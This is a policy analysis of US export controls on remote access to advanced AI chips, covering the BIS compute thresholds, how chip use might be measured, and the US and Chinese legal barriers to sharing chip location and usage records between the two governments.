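American export law has recently begun to address how chips are used as well as where they are. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts exports to foreign data centres that supply "significant volumes of compute" to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026.

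Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but had been renting them abroad. BIS advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) argues that the new rule appears to claim wider authority than before, and notes that BIS had supported a bill to grant that authority. The rule's legal basis may therefore change.

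An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give such companies access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips involved, including those in *linked data centres*, which share work over a network. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s would exceed the threshold.

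The rule also covers a customer elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company, or merely provides models to one, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Data centres that already serve restricted companies on this scale have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence to continue.

The rule exempts one use of chips from licensing. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that chips used exclusively for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, do not need a licence. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify. Katten advises companies to confirm that they can rely on the exemption, because the rule's preamble seems to contradict it.

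### A domestic reason to measure use

Although the rule concerns use, its threshold measures capacity. It adds up the chips' rated speeds and, on its face, does not depend on how long a customer has the chips or how heavily it uses them.

| Access for a Chinese company | Aggregate TPP | Most operations possible | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 757 H100s for a year | 11.98 million | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | No |
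| 758 H100s for one day | 12.00 million | 6.5 × 10²² | Yes, by 656 units |

A data centre could therefore comply without counting operations, but it does have to know which customer can use which chips. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects companies to need a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across all their customers, and Katten advises tracking it for each customer group across linked sites. Cloud providers already record chip-hours and network layout for billing. If they kept those records by chip, inspectors could later estimate how much computing power each customer had and which chips could have worked together.

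The recommendation exemption gives Commerce a reason to ask what kind of calculation a chip performs. Suppliers currently have to report the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks they made. If companies claimed the exemption for systems that secretly generated text, Commerce might want technical proof, and a data centre that could provide it might avoid delays. But contracts, customer statements and audits are cheaper, and Commerce may be content with them for years.

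The rule may discourage measurement. Its licence duty depends on "knowledge", so an operator that inspects workloads might discover that it needs a licence. BIS anticipated deliberate ignorance about customers, so if a data centre will not explain how it screens them, the exporter is legally presumed to know of a forbidden use. This encourages operators to collect ownership records, but gives them much less reason to examine what the chips are doing.

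So the rule creates a solid reason to record who has access to which chips, a weaker one to classify workloads and almost none to count operations. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a better reason to count them, because it applies to the amount of computation used in training. But European regulators rely on figures that developers report, and Ansari found no independent technical check on those figures in the EU, Britain or the United States.

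National Law Review notes that neither the rule nor the Chip Security Act covers data centres inside the United States, even when they rent computing power to Chinese companies.

Commerce could make the records more useful with little extra effort by asking operators to record chip-hours per customer alongside aggregate TPP. Ansari describes a proposal under which cloud providers would count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total neared a threshold, without looking at code or data. This count would miss customers who split their work among several providers, but would measure time as well as capacity. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

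### First step or dead end

Supporters of location checks can argue that chip use cannot be measured without them. A counter reading means little unless inspectors know which chip produced it and whether the other chips in the building have reported too. Much of the location-checking system can also be reused to measure use. The verifier can use the challenge that locates a chip to request a signed counter reading as well, and can check both responses with the same certificate.

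Critics can reply that a successful location check might remove the pressure to go further. The check works with keys already in the chips, so it gives chipmakers no reason to add counters. If smuggling fell, legislators could consider the problem solved, and companies that had paid for one system would resist paying for another. Congress has already shown limited interest by removing the named study of workload verification from the Chip Security Act.

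Fleet Intelligence somewhat weakens the critics' case because it already records chip use for maintenance, and industry will probably keep measuring use whatever the law requires. But Nvidia has no commercial need to make these readings convincing to China.

The risk of entrenchment therefore comes mainly from the chip hardware. A location rule issued in 2027 would still allow compute accounting later if its message format had room for a counter reading and chipmakers put a protected counter in their next design. Commerce can set the format, but the counter would probably depend on the chipmakers. If the chips sold in 2031 still had only debugging counters, negotiators would have to rely on ceilings, power meters, network taps and inspectors.

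## Legal limits on sharing chip data with foreign governments

Counter readings and location results help a rival state only if someone may lawfully share them. For example, an American cloud provider with a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, might hold a record of one chip's identifier, its site and its user, a Malaysian bank. That record would have to meet several legal requirements before it could be sent to China.

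| Step | Main legal gates | Who can open them |
|---|---|---|
| The provider gives the record to the US Commerce Department | The provider's contract with the bank; Malaysian law on data | The bank; the Malaysian government |
| Commerce passes it to another US agency | Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act | Commerce |
| Commerce gives it to China | Section 1761(h); the Trade Secrets Act; classification rules; promises to the provider | The Commerce Secretary; Congress; the agency that classified the record; the provider |
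| China uses it or passes it on | The terms on which China received it | China, in practice |

The Commerce Department has strong means of getting the record. The June draft of the Chip Security Act would let it demand the data, and export rules already give companies a reason to report. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempts companies headquartered in the US from the new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries if they meet certain reporting requirements.

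The provider could also send its own copy directly to China. Section 1761(h) would not stop the provider, because it applies to information that the government obtains under export law. The bank's contract or Malaysian law might still prevent the transfer.

### What section 1761(h) covers

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main statute behind American controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its confidentiality rule, section 1761(h), is in the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section. The June draft Huizenga offered applies this rule to the Chip Security Act "in the same manner and to the same extent". The final bill might not apply it. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate's version of the defence bill already contained the act, so negotiators could have used the Senate's wording.

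The rule protects information that the government receives through licence applications, reporting and record-keeping duties, enforcement and other export-control work. The Johor record clearly qualifies. Officials must withhold it from "public disclosure", and nobody can obtain it with a freedom-of-information request. The only exception is if the Commerce Secretary determines that releasing the information is in the national interest, which does not require the provider's consent or a vote in Congress.

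The rule's wording does not seem to forbid a confidential transfer to Beijing, since that is not obviously a "public" disclosure. But the rule does not authorise one either. Its provisions on sharing name Congress, its auditors at the Government Accountability Office, and federal agencies, but not foreign governments.

A company could argue that Congress listed everyone it wanted to receive the information. Commerce could reply that the list governs sharing inside the American government and leaves foreign policy to other laws. It could also point out that the protected material includes information "obtained or furnished" under an international agreement. Congress evidently expected the government to furnish some information to other countries, though the phrase only makes that information confidential and does not authorize furnishing more. Commerce has the stronger argument, but relying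 on it alone would be risky for an official.

Two smaller provisions could also matter. A congressional committee can request the records, and the full committee can vote to release confidential ones if it decides withholding them is contrary to the national interest. Agencies without export-enforcement powers can receive records only "on a case-by-case basis", which would suit a single inquiry but not a treaty office that needed new data daily.

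A different rule covers customs filings. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information* makes the export declarations that the Census Bureau collects confidential and limits them to official purposes that the Commerce Secretary authorises. If the United States and Malaysia wanted to compare lists of chips shipped and received, American officials would have to clear the customs data separately.

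### The Trade Secrets Act, classification and promises

The Trade Secrets Act is a bigger obstacle than section 1761(h), because it also covers disclosures that are not public. The Act makes it a crime for a federal official to reveal a company's confidential business information "in any manner or to any extent not authorized by law". An official who violates it must be removed from their job and can be imprisoned for up to a year. The number of chips a provider has in Johor, and who rents them, could well count as protected information about its operations.

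The official therefore needs a law that authorises the transfer. The obvious candidate is the Secretary's national-interest power, since a Secretary who may release a record publicly can presumably show it to one government in confidence. But that power is an exception to section 1761(h), so anyone who argues that the section does not cover confidential transfers can hardly rely on it for authority. A cautious official would treat the section as applying and ask the Secretary for a written determination.

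A regulation might also be enough to authorise sharing. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court accepted that a regulation can authorise disclosure if Congress granted the agency the underlying power and the agency followed the proper procedure. Commerce would still have to identify a statute that gives it the power to share chip records abroad.

Chrysler went to court to stop an agency from releasing its data. A chip company would find that harder, because section 1762 removes most ordinary court review. Commerce therefore has more freedom to share data, and companies have good reason to ask for a strict rule at the start.

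Classification can also restrict sharing. Under a 2009 executive order, the US government can classify information under its control if releasing it could be expected to damage national security. It can also classify a collection of individually harmless facts if together they reveal something sensitive. A record of one chip in Johor is unlikely to qualify, but a list of every chip that serves American defence contractors might. The agency that classified the list would have to declassify it or approve its release to China. If Malaysia had supplied part of the list in confidence, the US government would normally need Malaysia's agreement too.

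The US government may owe a company compensation if it discloses data it promised to keep confidential. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that disclosing pesticide data Monsanto had given to the Environmental Protection Agency could amount to taking the company's property if Monsanto had submitted the data while the law explicitly guaranteed confidentiality. The Court rejected the claim for data submitted after Congress had changed the law to allow disclosure, because Monsanto then knew the terms.

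The same distinction could apply to chip records. If Commerce promises strict secrecy in 2028 and shares the records in 2032, companies may have a claim for any resulting losses. If Commerce instead warns them in the first rule that a later agreement might require sharing, the claim is much weaker. Including this warning in 2027 would take almost no effort, but a warning added later would not cover records that companies had already submitted.

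### When showing a design is an export

American export rules can also restrict sharing chip designs, because they control technology as well as goods. They treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even if it happens in the United States. An engineer can "release" technology by explaining it, sending a file or letting a visitor inspect equipment that reveals it. An American laboratory would probably need a licence from BIS to let Chinese experts photograph the layers of a Blackwell chip.

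These rules do not cover *published information*, meaning information available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example on an open website. Since 2021, encryption source code that uses non-standard cryptography has qualified only if its publisher also notifies BIS and the National Security Agency. The exclusion works well for open designs such as Caliptra, the shared root of trust, but it covers only what the maker has published.

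| What Chinese experts would see | Does the exclusion cover it? |
|---|---|
| Caliptra's public circuit description and firmware | Yes |
| A published location protocol | Yes |
| The connections between the root of trust and the rest of a GPU, shown to a confidential panel | No, because a panel is not the public |
| Layout files and factory process details | No, unless the maker publishes them |
| An engineer's answer to a question about an unpublished part | No, if the answer reveals controlled technology |
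| The chip itself | No, because the exclusion covers information and not hardware |

A company generally doesn't need BIS's permission to publish its own unclassified design, but it does need permission to show the design only to a few Chinese inspectors. The law therefore makes full publication easier than confidential inspection, although chipmakers lose far more by publishing. The combination suggested earlier, with a public root of trust and a joint panel for its connections, would require a licence for the panel.

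BIS can grant that licence without Congress. It could also write a general exemption letting named inspectors see named parts of a design. But separate US rules limit how Americans can support advanced chip production in China, even through unpublished advice about otherwise uncontrolled items. A licence for inspections would need to cover such support too, or engineers might hesitate to explain even a published design.

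China is preparing similar restrictions. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries proposed export controls in October 2026 on 23 AI technologies, in areas that include chip design and computing clusters. The proposal would ban exports of some of these technologies and require a licence for others. Exporters must register exports of these technologies while the proposal is pending. Depending on the final list, Huawei might need a licence to show American inspectors how its chips protect their keys.

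### Chinese data law and data localisation

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities. BIS investigates crimes, so a Chinese cloud company that sent it location records without approval would be taking a serious risk. Fines can reach 5 million yuan (about $700,000) in severe cases.

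A joint inspectorate might avoid Article 36 by not counting as a law-enforcement body, but Chinese rules also require a security review before companies send "important data" abroad. A national inventory of AI chips could easily fall into that category, and officials might treat it as a state secret.

The Chinese government can grant all of these approvals if it wants to. Article 36 requires the authorities to handle foreign requests under China's treaties and agreements, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. A mutual agreement would fit that wording better than a unilateral American demand. If Beijing signed one, its data law would be less of an obstacle than any reluctance to approve each transfer on time.

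Other countries have *data-localisation laws*, which restrict the export of certain data or require companies to store it inside the country. The June draft would require Commerce to explain how its rule can work in such countries and to allow "novel or flexible approaches" where their laws call for them. For example, a provider could run the verifier and keep the signed evidence inside the country, and send Commerce only the verdict.

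Commerce could also accept a company's annual statement, but this would be less useful because later inspectors would have nothing to recheck. If evidence cannot leave the country, Commerce could require the provider to preserve it there and send out a digital fingerprint.

### End-use visits since 1998

The United States and China have some experience with checks on American goods in China. In an *end-use visit*, an American official goes to a foreign buyer to confirm that the buyer still has the goods and is using them as agreed. The Commerce Department reports that its checks in China began after President Clinton's June 1998 summit in Beijing, and that most of the first hundred involved high-performance computers.

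Cooperation has been intermittent since then. American officials complained of years of obstruction before the U.S. and Chinese commerce ministries agreed on procedures through an exchange of letters in April 2004. That October, Under Secretary Kenneth Juster said visits had become more routine, according to USINFO's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004). In a joint review, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) and its Chinese counterpart called full implementation of the agreement essential to high-technology trade.

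Beijing later allowed no end-use checks for more than two years. In October 2022, BIS introduced a penalty for buyers whose governments block checks. BIS can put these buyers on its Unverified List, which makes them harder to supply. Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks* explains that if a check is still incomplete 60 days later, BIS starts proceedings to move the buyer to the much stricter Entity List. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Enforcement of China Export Restrictions a Top Priority, Senate Hears* reports that Matthew Axelrod, then the head of export enforcement, told senators that more than 90 checks followed.

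In August 2023 the two countries also created a group to exchange information on export-control enforcement. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said its first meeting was meant to "reduce misunderstanding" and that American officials had explained how they expected the checks to work (Export Compliance Daily, 2023). The group is a forum for talks and does not provide a legal route for sharing company records.

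China has since written its control over visits into law. Under regulations in force since December 2024, anyone in China who receives a foreign government's request for an export-control visit must report it to the commerce ministry at once and may not accept without the ministry's consent. Hamamoto (2026), in *China's Reporting Regime for Strategic-Mineral Export Control Violations*, reports fines of up to 500,000 yuan, or 3 million yuan in serious cases. The rule covers visits and on-site verification, and a delay check from a server in another country is arguably neither. The chip's owner would still be unwise to answer one without asking the ministry first.

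The visits seem to be continuing. At a House hearing, members asked whether China was delaying checks. David Peters, Axelrod's successor, said he had "not yet seen evidence" that China was blocking requests for extended periods, the Lokmat Times reports. *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026) is his written testimony for the hearing.

BIS's own capacity is now at least as big a problem. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 post-shipment checks selected for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, against more than 9.3 million exports, or about one check per 14,600 exports. BIS selected 62 checks in 2022, 238 in 2023 and 174 in 2024. In the years when Beijing refused visits, most of the selected checks were probably in Hong Kong.

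The auditors found that 23 of the 642 checks had never taken place. Another 76 had stayed open past the deadline, half of them for more than a year. BIS managers learned of this only from the audit. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, staff had failed to put the Chinese parties on a watch list.

According to Kamlager-Dove in *RM Kamlager-Dove Delivers Opening Remarks*, BIS had only 11 officers making such checks overseas, though Congress had raised the agency's budget by 23% for 2026. So few officers would find it hard to inspect the 300-chip sample discussed earlier, particularly if the chips were at many sites.

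The visits offer a tested procedure for notice, consent and access, but they let American officials check American goods in China without giving China a matching right to visit data centres in Texas. They also depend on commercial pressure, since a Chinese buyer that refuses a visit may lose its supplies. An inspector checking Huawei chips in a Chinese data centre could not apply that pressure.

### The case for strict confidentiality

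Companies tell regulators more when they expect their answers to stay private. A provider that feared its customer list would reach Beijing might report as little as the law allowed, or describe its customers vaguely. Commerce would then catch fewer of the smugglers Congress wants the act to stop.

Location data can also endanger the sites it describes. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, warns that tracking could expose sensitive locations more than it protects them. In a war, an enemy could use a list of the largest data centres to choose targets. It could find many of these sites by satellite, but satellite images would not show which customers used them or which held spare capacity for the government.

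Investigators also have their own reasons to withhold data. BIS asked the auditors to remove enforcement-sensitive details from the published audit, which does not reveal what kinds of goods went unchecked. That information would show smugglers where BIS was not looking. A foreign government might pass such details to its own companies, and the United States could not take them back.

The Malaysian bank's interests also matter. It agreed to rent computing power, but it and its government may not have agreed to let China know about the rental. The June draft takes some account of these concerns by directing Commerce to prioritize reducing confidentiality risks when it considers later mechanisms.

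These are strong arguments against a general power to share. A future Secretary might use such a power to exchange customer records for an unrelated trade concession, and section 1761(h) arguably allows this already. The arguments are weaker against sharing a few agreed fields under an agreement that gives the United States the same data in return. Strict secrecy also has a drawback, because a rival that receives nothing has no reason to open its own records.

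### Four legal routes

| Route | Does it need Congress? | What it can cover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sharing clause in the statute | Yes | Any record that Commerce collects under the act | Congress has to agree before anyone knows the terms of a deal |
| Consent in export licences | No | Records about licensed exports | A company can consent only for itself |
| An executive agreement | No, if existing law already permits the transfer | Procedures, reciprocity and protection of the data | It cannot normally override a statute |
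| Totals or yes-or-no results | Usually not | Facts that identify no company | The rival cannot check them |

A sharing clause gives officials the clearest protection, because it would authorise the transfer for the purposes of the Trade Secrets Act. Chemical weapons law offers a model. 22 USC 6744 exempts companies' confidential information from freedom-of-information requests but makes an exception for staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the chemical weapons treaty. A federal regulation provides for disclosure to the organisation.

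Congress passed that law in 1998, after the United States joined the treaty. Opponents of an early clause can fairly argue that Congress should wait for an agreement here as well. Waiting would probably not prevent the government from sharing new records, but it would leave older ones open to claims like Monsanto's. An early clause that took effect only after Congress reviewed an agreement would address both concerns. It could list the fields that Commerce may share, require the other side to provide the same fields, and make Commerce log every transfer.

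It is probably too late to add a clause to the first statute, because Eastland reports that congressional leaders expected to release the defence package within days. The next annual defence bill, due in late 2027, would be a realistic second chance, since Commerce would be finishing its first rule at about the same time.

**Consent in licences** is quicker. BIS already attaches demanding conditions to chip exports, and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes strict certification requirements for sales to China. BIS could add a condition that the exporter agrees to let Commerce share its records under a future agreement. The exporter cannot consent for the Malaysian bank, so the provider would need similar wording in its customer contracts. For American cloud companies that no longer need a licence for Malaysia, BIS could put the condition in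 the reporting requirements that replace the licence.

An executive agreement, which the president makes without a Senate vote, could settle which records each side provides, who may read them and what happens after a leak. It would also make a national-interest determination easier to justify, and section 1761(h) would protect the information China sent in return. But the president could not use it to override the Trade Secrets Act or to make American companies report on chips in the United States that no existing law covers.

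**Totals and yes-or-no results** avoid many of these problems because they need not reveal any company's affairs, but they can still do so by accident. Suppose Johor had only two operators, one of them Chinese-owned with 5,000 chips. If Commerce told China that Johor had 12,000 chips in total, China could work out that the other operator had 7,000. Statistical agencies deal with this by withholding totals for small groups. China would also have to take Commerce's word for the total, so such results are better for a first exchange than for settling a dispute.

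None of the three routes that avoid Congress covers every record, but together they would allow limited sharing to begin. Companies could agree to share a few fields, the two governments could settle the procedure, and officials could withhold anything classified. The June draft also requires Commerce, before it issues the final rule, to ask the public how "entities" should securely share information. If that wording survives, the proposed rule would be due around September 2027, and anyone who wanted the rule to warn companies about later sharing could ask then.
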